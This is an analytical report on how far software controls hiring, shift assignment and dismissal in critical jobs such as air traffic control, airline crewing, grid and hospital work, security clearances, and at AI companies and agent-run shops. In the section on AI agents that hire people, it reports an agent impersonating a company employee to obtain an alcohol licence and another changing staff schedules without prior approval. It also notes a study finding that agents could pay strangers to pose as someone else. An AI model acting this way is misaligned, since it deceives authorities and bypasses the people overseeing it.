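Dismissal without any human decision is probably uncommon among ordinary employees and more common on platforms, but no count exists for either group. The Amsterdam rulings are the clearest evidence that it happens. Many remote platform workers also face a policy of immediate suspension for poor performance.

Platforms can remove workers more easily than employers can because they only have to close an account, and no manager has to explain the decision in person. Dismissing an employee normally takes more steps, and a supervisor at Amazon or an investigator at BNSF had at least a formal chance to intervene. But that person may still be carrying out the software's decision. If every engineer who reaches zero a third time loses his job, the investigator signs off on dismissals and delays them but never prevents one.

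In critical work, the BNSF case suggests that dismissals follow a fixed rule and a person signs off on them, rather than a learned model dismissing people on its own. One railway can't represent hospitals or control rooms, but they have similar reasons to keep a person involved, since licensed operators are much harder to replace than delivery drivers. That difficulty could also make managers reluctant to dismiss anyone, whatever the score. Where managers enforce a score strictly, the people who set its thresholds have more influence over who keeps their job than the person who signs the dismissal letter.

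## How are power, transport and health services staffed?

Software has less control over who directs aircraft in the United States than over who packs boxes in a warehouse, but it has more control in other critical jobs. It phones power-line repair crews at night, plans airline pilots' trips and approves some security clearances without anyone reading the file. Its control varies even within an occupation, because separate procedures determine who may hold a job, who works a given shift and who loses the job.

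### Air traffic control

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) employs more than 14,000 controllers at over 300 towers and radar centres. Applicants without experience must reach a set standard on a computerised aptitude exam before the FAA selects them and checks their health and background. In *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026*, published in May, the FAA planned to hire 2,200 trainees in the 2026 financial year and expected 743 people to fail or leave at its Academy and another 208 to do so in later training. Software can therefore exclude an applicant at the exam, under a standard that people set, but after that instructors mostly decide who qualifies.

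The FAA may give software a larger role in training. In March 2026 it asked for ideas for a system to track Academy students' performance and predict who might drop out, according to Sweetspot (2026), a site that lists government contracts. Such a system would only inform instructors (degree 1 on the four-step scale), unless the Academy used the predictions to decide whose training to end.

The FAA uses almost no software to roster air traffic controllers. It "does not use any automated scheduling optimization tools", and local managers draw up rosters and record working time by hand. Managers and the controllers' union negotiate each facility's "basic watch schedule", which sets the hours, shift rotation and regular days off. When somebody calls in sick, a manager finds the replacement.

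That replacement is often working overtime. The FAA spent $53 million on overtime for air traffic controllers in 2013 and $259 million in 2025. Over the same period, the average time a controller spent directing traffic in an eight-hour shift fell slightly, from 4.12 hours to 4.01. It had been 4.68 hours in 2008. The FAA says better scheduling tools could raise the average above five hours, which would have the same effect as filling its vacancies.

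On paper, the FAA has enough air traffic controllers for the country as a whole. It had about 11,000 fully certified controllers in April 2026 and wants 12,563. If 11,000 controllers did the work that 12,563 would do at today's average time directing traffic, each would direct traffic for about 4.6 hours, less than in 2008. But a controller with a spare hour in a quiet tower can't use it to direct aircraft somewhere else. The National Academies' *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025) found that about 30% of facilities were more than 10% below their staffing targets and another 30% were more than 10% above.

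The committee found some support for the FAA's view. Overtime had risen even at facilities that were not short of staff, which suggests that poor scheduling was partly responsible. But the committee raised the issue late in its work and did not have time to analyze it thoroughly.

Controllers object to time on position as a measure. It leaves out compulsory training, reading weather and procedural updates, and instructors' debriefs with trainees after they leave the radar screen. Dave Riley, a retired controller, called it a "cherry-picked metric" in the Washington Examiner's *FAA leaves air traffic controller raises in limbo amid mounting strain* (2026). A program that rostered people to maximise time on position would count an hour spent debriefing a trainee as wasted, even though the agency urgently needs more trainees to qualify.

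### Sixteen years of scheduling software

The FAA has tried to automate its rosters before. In 2010 it spent $17 million on OPAS, a commercial scheduling program, for testing. By 2018, when the US Department of Transportation's inspector general reviewed the project, air traffic services in Australia, Canada and Germany were using the same program (*FAA Remains Several Years Away From a Standardized Controller Scheduling Tool*, 2018).

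OPAS had three parts. The first built yearly work patterns from past traffic. The second assigned controllers to shifts, for a roster that managers would post 28 days ahead. On the day, the third showed managers how leave, training and last-minute changes affected coverage and overtime. The inspector general expected most of the benefit to come from this last part.

In June 2012 the FAA and the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), the controllers' union, agreed to test OPAS at three facilities. NATCA pulled out in 2014, saying the FAA was unwilling to collaborate. In 2016 the two sides agreed to introduce the program everywhere, and the labour contract published by NATCA (2016) has an appendix on the program's parameters. The union therefore had a say in what the software would do before it was in use.

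The same contract also made the software harder to introduce, because OPAS needed changes to handle the contract's rules on overtime, shifts and fatigue. In September 2017 the FAA limited OPAS to managers planning the annual schedule and gave daily scheduling to a second program, which was still in development. By then, according to DOT OIG, an "off the shelf" purchase had become a customised project with no firm completion date. The two programs were expected to cost $42.1 million through 2022.

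In January 2024 the FAA (2024) asked vendors for a new system that could schedule 20,000 employees. The agency said its existing scheduler was used only for limited management functions, in an explanation reproduced by OrangeSlices AI, a site that follows government contracts. Two years later the workforce plan called it "difficult to understand why" nobody had deployed such tools. The inspector general's account explains much of this. The FAA and the union fell out, and the agency then kept changing the software's purpose.

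A working program might at least have enforced rest rules, but only those the FAA kept in force. Most facilities have long used weekly patterns in which each shift starts earlier than the last, often ending with a midnight shift. Many controllers like this because it gives them at least 80 hours off between working weeks, but the National Academies committee warned that it leaves too little time for proper sleep before the midnight shift. The FAA had ordered longer breaks, but its *Basic Watch Schedules* (2025) suspended the requirement for 12 hours off before a midnight shift in the 2026 rosters.

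### How many controllers are enough?

A staffing target determines how many posts there are to fill, though it doesn't choose who fills them. The FAA's 2026 plan cut the target from 14,633 controllers to 12,563. With 11,000 certified controllers at work, that change alone reduced the apparent shortage from about 3,600 to about 1,600.

Most of the cut may come from one number. The FAA's model multiplies up the staff it needs to allow for the time controllers spend on leave, in training and on other duties. The plan lowered this "availability factor" from 2.14 to 1.87. If the old target rose and fell in proportion to the factor, the change would by itself give:

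14,633 × 1.87 ÷ 2.14 ≈ 12,787

That accounts for about 1,850 of the 2,070 posts that disappeared from the target.

NATCA helped develop the earlier target in 2023. It had no part in the new plan, Ryan reports in *FAA Lowers Controller Staffing Target*. The union considers the research behind the new model faulty, according to Daleo in *ATCs Left Out of FAA Staffing Model Change, Union Says*.

That research is the National Academies report, which the FAA says found the agency's traditional models "valid and sound". The committee was more guarded. It preferred the traditional approach and thought the method developed with NATCA, which was behind the old target, probably overestimated the staff required, but it could not establish the accuracy of either. It also warned that the traditional approach, which is behind the new target, may allow too little time for training and other duties.

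### Transfers, dismissals and the October deal

Software has a clearer role when controllers ask to move between facilities. NATCA's *Temporary NCEPT SOP modifications for the August 27, 2026, NCEPT panel* (2026) describes how one program collects the requests and passes them to another. The panel starts with the facility that most needs staff and ranks the candidates by how long they have been certified where they work now. After each selection, it recalculates which facilities can gain or release people. The ranked lists are "for reference purposes only", and no selection is final until a quality check, so the ranking is a recommendation (degree 2).

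The procedure has moved few controllers to where they are needed. The National Academies committee found that an average of 218 controllers a year left overstaffed facilities, but only 45 of them went to understaffed ones. Most controllers had asked to go somewhere else, and the program only ranks volunteers, so it can't send controllers to New York if they don't ask to go.

Controllers seldom lose their jobs because of their performance. The FAA expected resignations, removals and deaths combined to account for 165 of its 1,711 losses in 2026. The legal requirement for most controllers to retire at 56, regardless of performance, matters more. The FAA now pays bonuses to controllers who could retire earlier but stay on.

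The FAA promised "modern, automated scheduling tools" in a May 2026 press release (FAA, 2026), but the changes it has agreed to since then rely on people. Congress had made a 2.8% pay rise for controllers conditional on improvements such as better scheduling. Under the deal that released the money in October, local managers and union representatives will write guidelines for matching shifts to expected traffic (Shepardson and Oladipo, *US air traffic controllers to get 2.8% pay raise under FAA deal*, 2026). The FAA will also track controllers' time and transfer more controllers to the facilities with the worst shortages (Ryan, *FAA, NATCA Agree To 2.8% Controller Pay Increase*, 2026).

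The AI tools the FAA has announced since May manage flights. They include two software platforms that would reduce congestion by adjusting flights before departure. In November the FAA took an AI-powered traffic system nationwide to cut delays, as Broderick reports in *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide* (2026). These tools could change a controller's workload on a given night, but they don't choose which controllers work.

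Time tracking could matter more for staffing in the long run, because once the FAA has a detailed record of each controller's hours, a scheduling program or a performance score will be much easier to build.

### How airlines assign crews

People decide whether an airline pilot is qualified, through licensing, medical certification and regular checks of flying skill. Software has far more influence over which flights a qualified pilot works.

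Large airlines usually assign crews in three steps. First, a program joins flights into trips that start and end at a crew's home base and comply with the limits on duty and rest. It chooses the set of trips that covers every flight at the lowest cost. Shop rosters are filled by the same kind of optimisation, but airline crews must also be in the right city. Pilots then bid for the trips they want, and at most large US airlines a program awards them in order of seniority. On the day of travel, recovery software proposes new assignments when weather or a fault disrupts the plan.

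At the planning stage, the software decides most assignments unless a planner changes them (degree 3). A tired pilot can also refuse an assignment that meets every limit in the program, because US rules require each pilot to state before a flight that he or she is fit for duty. In an office or shop, the person who can overrule the software is normally a manager.

Recovery software needs accurate records of where crews are. Suppose an airline cancels a flight from Dallas to Denver, but the system still shows its crew arriving in Denver. The program assigns them an evening departure from Denver, and that aircraft has nobody to fly it because the crew is still in Dallas. If cancellations make 900 crew records wrong every hour and schedulers can correct 600 by phone, the backlog grows by 300 an hour. Even a perfect optimiser would then assign crews to flights from airports where they aren't present.

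After a winter storm in December 2022, Southwest Airlines cancelled 16,900 flights and stranded more than two million passengers, by the US Department of Transportation's count. Southwest's chief operating officer, Andrew Watterson, told a Senate committee in February 2023 that last-minute cancellations came too fast for the crew software, and that staff had to rebuild assignments by hand. The pilots' union described crews waiting hours on the phone for instructions. The department fined the airline $140 million for how it treated passengers, including slow refunds and poor customer service, so the fine is not an official finding about the software.

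Delta Air Lines had a similar problem in July 2024, after a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while other airlines recovered sooner. Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, said a crew-tracking tool could not process the number of changes caused by the shutdown. Delta has blamed CrowdStrike, but both CrowdStrike and Microsoft have disputed its account of why the recovery took so long. The evidence for the crew-tracking tool's role comes mainly from Delta itself.

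IndiGo, India's largest airline, cancelled 2,507 flights and delayed 1,852 from 3 to 5 December 2025, after new Indian rules to reduce pilot fatigue came fully into force on 1 November. Among other changes, the rules cut the number of night landings a pilot could make. In January 2026 India's aviation regulator published the findings of an inquiry, which blamed excessive optimisation, poor preparation for the new rules, weaknesses in the supporting software, and management failures. The airline had designed its rosters to get the most duty out of its crews, which left little margin for recovery.

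Such a margin can disappear quickly. In an invented example, an airline needs 1,000 pilots on duty each day and has 1,040 available. If new rest rules reduce availability by 6%, it has about 978, 22 short of what it needs. A program that minimises cost will count the original 40 spare pilots as an unnecessary expense unless somebody sets it to keep a reserve.

To restore flights after a staff shortage caused partly by tight rosters, the regulator temporarily exempted IndiGo from some of the night-duty rules meant to prevent fatigue. It later fined the airline and ordered it to relieve the head of its operations control centre of his duties. The regulator held managers responsible for the airline's roster planning, regardless of any part the software had played.

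The three failures show human dependence on the software more than they show software acting autonomously. Schedulers at Southwest and Delta had the authority to replace any assignment, but they could not do so quickly enough for thousands of crews. An override that takes ten minutes by phone helps little when the next hundred flights are already waiting.

### Electricity

Control-room operators and line crews work for the same companies, but software plays a very different part in choosing them.

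In the North American grid, operators who direct the flow of power in real time must hold a certificate from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets mandatory reliability standards. They earn it by passing an exam and keep it through continuing training. Because few people are qualified for any one control room, operators usually work a fixed rotation that a supervisor plans well ahead. A program may keep the roster, but an optimiser has few options when only two certified people are off duty and rested.

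After a storm, a power company may need dozens of people at two in the morning to repair lines. Many American utilities use automated call-out software, such as ARCOS, to find them. It phones or messages workers in an order set by the union contract and records who accepts. A common rule is to start with whoever has the fewest overtime hours.

Suppose a company needs two people for a six-hour repair, and the contract charges those hours to anyone who works, declines or doesn't answer.

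| Worker | Overtime charged before | Response | Overtime charged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dee | 62 | No answer | 68 |
| Eli | 71 | Accepts | 77 |
| Fay | 74 | Declines | 80 |
| Gus | 90 | Accepts | 96 |
| Hal | 93 | The software never reaches him | 93 |

The software selects Eli and Gus on its own (degree 4), in the order the contract sets. No supervisor has compared the five workers or needs to be awake. Next time, the software will call Hal before Gus.

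Supervisors can usually bypass the list, but if they skip someone without good reason, the union may file a grievance and the company may have to pay the person it missed. The contract makes overrides expensive to prevent favouritism. This works well as long as the list contains everything that matters. If nobody has recorded that Gus finished a 14-hour shift at ten, the program will treat him as available at two.

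Nuclear plants have tighter rules. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the people who operate a reactor's controls, and its fatigue rules limit them to 16 hours of work in any 24 and 72 hours in any seven days. Software can add up the hours and show when someone is over the limit, but people have to decide whether to make an exception. A shift manager must judge that the extra work is needed for safety or security, and a supervisor must assess the worker face to face.

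### Hospitals

In the United States, software plays a large part in deciding who can become a nurse. The national licensing exam, the NCLEX, is run by a computer that chooses each question based on the candidate's previous answers. In most cases it ends the exam once it can place her ability above or below the passing standard with 95% confidence. No examiner judges her answers. She must pass to get a licence, but the nursing regulator in her state grants it and can refuse it on other grounds.

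Electronic rosters on hospital wards record each nurse's contract hours, leave, skills and requests, and many can fill empty shifts automatically. The ward manager normally adjusts the draft before it is published. For example, she may know that two nurses should not share a night shift because both are new, though both are qualified. The software is at degree 2 if she considers the draft, and at degree 3 if the draft will be published unless she objects.

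Nurse-booking apps shift more of the choice of who works to the platform. A hospital or care home posts a shift, and a nurse whose licence is on file claims it or, on some apps, bids an hourly rate for it. The ward manager may first meet her when she arrives. *Uber for Nursing* (Wells and Ustek Spilda, 2024), a report for the Roosevelt Institute, a left-leaning American think tank, draws on interviews with 29 nurses and nursing assistants who used such apps. Workers said that their ratings fell when they cancelled a shift, and that they got little or no orientation when they arrived at unfamiliar facilities.

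The 29 interviews identify safety risks that a licence check would miss. A nurse who expects a cancellation to hurt her rating has a reason to work while sick, and a fully qualified nurse may not know where a particular ward keeps its emergency equipment. The interviews can't show how often these problems occur.

Employers typically dismiss a nurse only after a manager has investigated, and a regulator decides whether she keeps her licence. A staffing app, like other platforms, can simply suspend a nurse's account, in which case she loses one source of shifts but keeps her licence.

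A cyberattack on 11 December 2021 showed how much hospitals depend on this software. Criminals locked part of UKG's Kronos cloud service, which many hospitals and other employers used to record hours and manage schedules. UKG told customers to find other ways of working because repairs could take weeks. Hospitals went back to paper and spreadsheets. Some paid staff by repeating an earlier pay cheque, so people who had worked extra shifts were underpaid.

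The best-documented harm was to workers' pay. Hospitals kept wards open, so managers could evidently still staff a shift without the software. But this took extra work during a wave of COVID-19, and most of the staff were permanent employees the managers already knew. Managers at a hospital that filled a large share of its shifts through an app would have fewer people they could phone to cover a shift.

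### Clearance and access to sites

Many critical posts require a security clearance or permission to enter a site unaccompanied. Decisions to grant or refuse them determine who is eligible before anyone draws up a roster, and in one case software can make the decision on its own.

The US Department of Defense uses electronic adjudication for some lower-level clearances. Software compares the results of a background investigation with rules that people have approved. If the file is complete and raises no concern under those rules, the software grants eligibility without an adjudicator reading the file (degree 4). Otherwise, the file goes to a person. The most sensitive access involves a fuller investigation and normally needs an adjudicator.

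The software can therefore approve applicants on its own, but only a person can refuse them. Executive Order 12968 also gives people who are refused a written explanation and a right of appeal. These rules protect applicants better than they protect the public, since the dangerous mistake is to clear the wrong person. If a court record is missing from a file, the file looks clean. A human adjudicator wouldn't see the record either, but might notice an odd gap between jobs.

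After someone is cleared, automated checks keep looking for events such as arrests and serious debts. An alert does not normally end a clearance by itself, because staff must first confirm that it concerns the right person and decide whether it matters. The software is at degree 1 or 2 when it flags someone, but it has more influence over the many cleared people it does not flag, because nobody has a reason to look at them again.

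At nuclear plants, a person must decide which workers get unescorted access. Under the federal rule 10 CFR 73.56, the plant collects a worker's employment, credit and criminal history and arranges a psychological assessment. A "reviewing official" must then evaluate all the information and decide whether to grant, refuse or withdraw access. Software can assemble the file or recommend a decision, but the plant would break the rule if it let software grant access without that official. Workers who are refused access can ask for an independent internal review.

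The rule for the electricity grid is looser. For access to the more important computer systems that control the grid, NERC's standard CIP-004 requires an identity check, a seven-year criminal-record check, and a process for authorising access according to need. The company decides what counts as a need and how to assess the results of the checks. Unlike the nuclear rule, the standard does not assign each decision to a named type of official. A company could probably let software approve routine requests under written criteria, as long as it kept the required records.

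CIP-004 is stricter about removing access. Within 24 hours of dismissing someone, a company must remove the person's ability to enter sites and use systems remotely. The easiest way to meet that deadline is to connect the personnel database to the badge readers and log-in system, so that software removes access once a person has decided on the dismissal. But if a clerk marks the wrong operator as dismissed, the software could lock a qualified person out of the control room before anyone notices.

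The numbers in the table are degrees on the four-step scale, from informing (1) to deciding alone (4). "People" means software has no established role in the choice beyond keeping records. The degrees describe typical arrangements, mostly in the United States, and employers differ.

| Post | Who may hold it | Who works tonight | Who loses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic controller | 4 for failing the aptitude exam; people for selection and certification | People | People, or the retirement age fixed by law |
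| Airline pilot | People | 3 for planned trips; 2 or 3 during disruption | People |
| Grid control-room operator | People, after a certification exam | People; 1 where software lists who is free | People; 4 for cutting off access afterwards |
| Power-line worker | People | 4 for emergency call-outs, in the order the contract sets | People |
| Nuclear reactor operator | People | People; 1 for counting hours | People |
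| Employed hospital nurse | 4 for failing the licensing exam; people for the licence and hiring | 2 or 3 | People |
| Nurse working through an app | As above for the licence; up to 4 for joining the app | 3 or 4 | Up to 4 for the account; people for the licence |
| Holder of a lower-level defence clearance | 4 for approving a clean file; people for refusal | Does not arise | 1 or 2 for alerts; people for withdrawal |

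## How are the people who build and run AI systems chosen?

Nobody needs a licence to build an advanced AI system. Nurses and grid operators have to pass an exam before they can work, but AI companies and their suppliers set their own standards for almost everyone they take on. Their workforce includes the people who write and grade training data, the companies' own researchers and engineers, and the technicians and guards at data centres. Software seems to have the most control over who is chosen to write and grade training data.

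### Data workers

A language model learns partly from material that people make for it, such as sample answers, labels, and rubrics that list what a good answer should contain. Mercor, an American start-up, recruits people to make this material for AI companies. *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, a Conversations with Tyler interview with Mercor's chief executive, mentions economists who build evaluation frameworks and poets who earn $150 an hour.

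One data worker has little influence over a model, but a rubric they write can apply to many answers. If a pharmacist's rubric omits a dangerous drug interaction, training may reward thousands of answers that omit it too.

Mercor's founders first matched developers with companies by hand, using WhatsApp and Google Sheets. By mid-2023 they could no longer keep up, so they built an AI interviewer that gives applicants a structured 20-minute video assessment, according to Contrary Research, an investment firm's research service. It tailors its questions to the applicant's CV and helps companies "filter out weaker candidates", according to Emergence Capital, another investor, on its page *Brendan Foody, Co-Founder & CEO*.

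The interviewer could be anywhere from degree 2 to degree 4 on the four-step scale, depending on what recruiters do with low scorers. The higher degrees are plausible for a company that recruits thousands of people at a time. Micro1 also supplies experts to AI companies, and its AI interviews eliminated 95% of those who completed them in the experiment described earlier. But investors' descriptions of a product are poor evidence of how recruiters use it.

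Workers are often removed for reasons unrelated to their scores. Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* reports that Mercor told thousands of contractors their work on a large project for Meta was over. Some said Mercor then offered them similar work for less pay. When companies decide to end a whole project, everyone on it loses their place regardless of performance. Software could still influence who is invited to the next project.

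Mercor also monitors individual contractors, who have to install time-tracking software so that the company can check they aren't cutting corners, a spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal, according to Futurism. That is degree 1 if a manager looks into each problem, and a higher degree if a low figure automatically ends the contract. The spokeswoman added that Mercor had caught some contractors using AI to rate the output of AI models. Careful selection then achieves little, because a model is making the judgements instead of the person who passed the interview. The model's preference for its own output could also skew the ratings.

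Elon Musk's company xAI employed many of its data workers directly. In September 2025 it dismissed at least 500 of the people who trained its chatbot, Grok, and notified them by email on a Friday night, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators* (2025). Shortly before, it had asked staff to take tests on subjects ranging from medicine and coding to Grok's "personality", Business Insider reported. The team's new leader said the tests would help sort people by their strengths and interests.

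It is unclear how much the results counted. Managers may have weighed them alongside other information, which would put any marking software at degree 1, or they may have applied a pass mark, which would give the software much more control. The company had also decided to shrink its team of generalists while hiring more specialists, so generalists' jobs were at risk before they took the test. According to Business Insider's *Inside xAI's tumultuous month*, the team's leader told staff who survived the first round that the lay-offs were over, but xAI then dismissed more of them.

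### Employees of AI companies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes one of its hiring tests in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026). Applicants for performance engineering, the job of making models run faster, had to speed up a program for a simulated chip. More than 1,000 people took the test. Given the same time limit, Claude Opus 4 did better than most applicants, and Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best of them. Anthropic could no longer tell from a high score whether an applicant was an excellent engineer or an average one who had asked Claude, so it had to redesign the test.

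A simulator can measure how fast a program runs without deciding whom to hire, so this test is evidence of degree 1 or 2. Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, have also advertised jobs through Greenhouse and Ashby, two recruitment programs that offer AI features. As with Workday, an employer can use either program without turning on those features.

People probably choose most senior researchers. There are few of them, managers often know their work already, and rival companies compete to recruit them. An AI company that receives thousands of applications for a junior post has the same reason as any other large employer to let software reject most of them. Rejection by software would be degree 3 or 4, but the known use of a recruitment program doesn't show that the software rejects applicants in this way.

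It is less clear how much control software has over performance review. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers how much staff use AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), where researchers spend their time, how many experiments they run and how many lines of code change. OpenAI presents these as measures of the company's progress. If a manager used the same figures to rank individuals, a researcher could improve her ranking by splitting one careful experiment into five small ones.

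Outsiders also know little about how AI companies watch their own staff for theft or leaks. The companies have some reason to keep this secret, because a published list of warning signs would help a thief avoid detection. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had introduced fingerprint checks for certain rooms and restricted which employees could know about sensitive projects. A fingerprint reader can refuse entry by itself (degree 4), but a person has normally decided whose prints will open the door. Software that flagged an employee as a possible leaker would have a more serious role, because she could lose her access and her job as a result.

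### Data-centre staff

When a server fails in a data centre, monitoring software usually detects the fault and opens a ticket recording where it is and how urgent it seems. A program or a shift leader then assigns the ticket to a technician. If the program assigns tickets and the shift leader can reassign them, the program is at degree 3 for that task, although a manager may have decided weeks earlier who would be on shift.

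Sometimes software makes a repair itself, so no one has to be chosen to do it. Facebook's *Making Facebook Self-Healing* (2011) describes a program that diagnosed faulty servers and fixed those it could. Two engineers maintained the program, which the company estimated did the work of 200 full-time system administrators.

Control over access is easier to document than control over shifts. According to Microsoft's public description of security at its Azure data centres, anyone who wants to enter must give a business reason, which Microsoft employees must approve. The permission covers a particular area and expires after a set period. So people decide who may enter, as they do at nuclear plants, and software enforces the decision and ends access on schedule (degree 4). A technician whose repair overruns may have to find someone to renew her access before she can finish.

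Guards often work for outside security firms, which use programs such as TrackTik to draw up rosters and record whether a guard has scanned each checkpoint on patrol. The roster is typically at degree 2 or 3, as in other shift work. The patrol record can mislead just as a warehouse worker's score can, because a guard who stops to investigate an open door will reach the next checkpoint late. These degrees reflect how such programs generally work, and practice may differ at the data centres that train the largest models.

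### AI agents that hire people

In a few experiments, an AI agent has recruited staff itself. Andon Labs, a research company in San Francisco, gives agents real businesses to run. At its café in Stockholm, an agent called Mona posted job advertisements on Indeed and LinkedIn, interviewed applicants by phone and hired the baristas, according to Euronews (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in June that the agent also screened CVs and made the offers autonomously. This is degree 4, which goes further than any of the hiring software described earlier, because that software left the final choice to a person.

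Mona, an AI agent that runs on Google's Gemini, invited applicants to in-person interviews that it had no way of attending. Fresh Cup's *A Company Gave an AI Agent Free Rein to Run a Cafe* reports that Mona also impersonated an Andon Labs employee to get an alcohol licence.

Andon Labs' other experiment is Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026. The company gave an agent called Luna $100,000 to spend and let it choose the stock and hire the staff. Fortune reports two full-time workers, while Pirate Wires (2026) reports three hires, including a part-timer. Luna picked the employees, but their contracts are with Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay, so a company still had to take on the legal duties of an employer.

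In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna, an AI boss, had fired a worker, which the company believed was a first. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that Luna's staff handbook called for a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days. At that rate, a worker would reach three after about four shifts. But Luna no longer had the handbook in its memory and kept excusing the lateness.

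Andon Labs intervened and told the agent, Luna, to search its memory for the rules and then consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna first recommended a formal warning and then dismissal, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Luna had also advised giving the news in a conversation, so a person had to deliver it.

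So Luna was at degree 2, and perhaps not fully. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, admitted that the company's leading question had made the expected answer clear, according to Nasha Niva's retelling of a TIME article. The company replayed the scenario with other AI models and concluded that the most advanced ones would also have dismissed the worker. If the replays included the same hint, they may show only that advanced models are good at picking up hints.

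Luna may have had more control over shifts. Andon Labs' *On Running a Real Business*, a post written by the agent, lists changes to staff schedules among the things Luna did without prior human approval. This is weak evidence because it is an agent's account of its own actions, and Luna had also lost track of its own handbook.

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets any AI agent hire people for physical tasks. The agent describes a task, offers a price and pays through the site. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that the platform claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups in July, and that the agents usually work for a company or a developer.

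Sign-ups are a poor measure of how many people agents have hired. *Rent-a-Human* (Landes, 2026) reports that early on, when RentAHuman claimed more than 70,000 workers, researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. Thirty people applied to collect a package for $40, but the task still wasn't done. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing.

Many of the employers may not be agents either. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 tasks on the site and found that 99, about a third, came through channels meant for software. People may have posted most of the others by hand, and a simple script can use the software channels without any AI. The study also found six kinds of abuse, including credential fraud and impersonation. Nobody on the site seems to be filling critical posts, but an agent that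 can pay a stranger to pose as someone else could get around the checks that protect those posts.

### Replacing researchers instead of choosing them

Hiring and scheduling software affects which person does a job. If an AI agent does the job itself, there is no person to choose, so the four-step scale doesn't cover it. For example, a training run may need watching overnight in case the model stops learning or the hardware fails. A company could use software to pick the engineer on duty, or it could have an agent watch the run instead of an engineer.

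OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, unaided, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents did best at monitoring training runs (79% success) and much worse at writing the code that serves models to users (25%).

These percentages don't mean that agents do nearly half of OpenAI's research. They cover only tasks that somebody gave to an agent, and researchers presumably hold back those they expect it to fail. Somebody also has to check the results. If the delegated tasks would take people H hours, agents complete a share p of them, and checking takes a share c of the original time, then the time saved is:

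H × (p − c)

Suppose a laboratory has 200 researchers who each work 40 hours a week, and they give agents tasks that would otherwise take 2,400 of their 8,000 hours. Checking the agents' work takes a tenth of the original time, and a failed attempt is worthless. At a success rate of 23%, the laboratory saves 312 hours a week, or the work of about eight people. At 46%, it saves 864 hours, or the work of about 22. Doubling the success rate nearly triples the saving because checking takes 240 hours in both cases.

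Now suppose that the same laboratory hires 20 people a year and that new screening software changes a third of those choices. After a year, about seven of its 200 researchers are people it would not otherwise have hired. The agents have taken on three times as much work, without waiting for vacancies. Screening software could still matter more for a particular post, such as the head of security. For research as a whole, more capable agents will probably change who does the work more quickly than any hiring tool could.

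The laboratory could run more experiments instead of dismissing 22 people. OpenAI said in September that the number of experiments per researcher had reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025 (Fortune, 2026). In Anthropic's *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have been done. Research can therefore shift towards agents while the number of researchers stays the same or grows.

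OpenAI says its staff still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. A person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully.

AI agents may concentrate research among fewer people. Fortune reports that a few OpenAI staff are comfortable running many agents, while most use them sparingly. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, and Udinmwen reports that some used as much as $23,000 a day. At those prices, a manager who sets the budget for agents strongly influences who can do research, even if she never hires or promotes anyone.

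Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours where researchers could bring them technical problems. The teams have stopped holding them because AI agents now handle much of that work, and the company didn't have to hire, reassign or dismiss anyone to make the change.

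## Does human review change what the software chose?

In most of the cases so far, a person could have changed the software's choice. A recruiter can open the files of low-ranked applicants, and a ward manager can redraw a roster. How much control the software has in practice depends on how often they change its choices, and the value of their review depends on whether those changes are improvements.

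### Measuring the software's influence

One way to measure the influence of a recommendation is to take a given candidate and compare her chances with and without it:

effect = P(chosen if recommended) − P(chosen if not recommended)

An effect of 0 means the software's recommendation makes no difference to the reviewer's decision, while an effect of 1 means the reviewer always follows the recommendation, so the review adds nothing.

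Suppose a grid company has 200 equally good applications for its trainee posts. As a test, it picks 100 at random and tells a recruiter, who believes it, that its software recommended them. She shortlists 70 of those 100 and 30 of the others, so the effect of a recommendation is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. She would produce the same numbers if she followed the software without thinking in 40% of cases and judged the other 60% herself, shortlisting half of them.

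The company can't get this number from its ordinary records. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants are strong, and the recruiter never looks at the software's recommendations. She and the software each independently pick 80% of the strong applicants and 20% of the weak ones. She will shortlist 68% of the people the software recommended and 32% of the rest. The gap is 0.36, even though the software didn't influence her. They agree because they are both fairly good at spotting strong applicants.

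The gap can also be small when the software has a veto. In the micro1 experiment, recruiters picked 35 finalists from the 286 people who passed the AI interview and none from the more than 5,000 who failed it. The gap is only 0.12 because most people who passed were not picked either, but failing the interview ruled a person out. It therefore helps to look separately at the people the software did not recommend. Bommasani and colleagues say employers that use pymetrics typically reject the people it does not recommend, so its recommendations may often work as a veto too.

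### What people do with biased advice

Most employers say a person checks the software's decisions. In a 2024 survey by Resume Builder, 21% of companies said they reject applicants without human review. The other 79% presumably expect their reviewers to notice if the software is biased.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people would do so. They analysed the choices of 528 Americans who played recruiters for 16 occupations, half high-status (such as construction manager) and half low-status (such as housekeeper). For each vacancy, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four of the applicants were equally well qualified, of whom two were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified, to catch participants who weren't paying attention.

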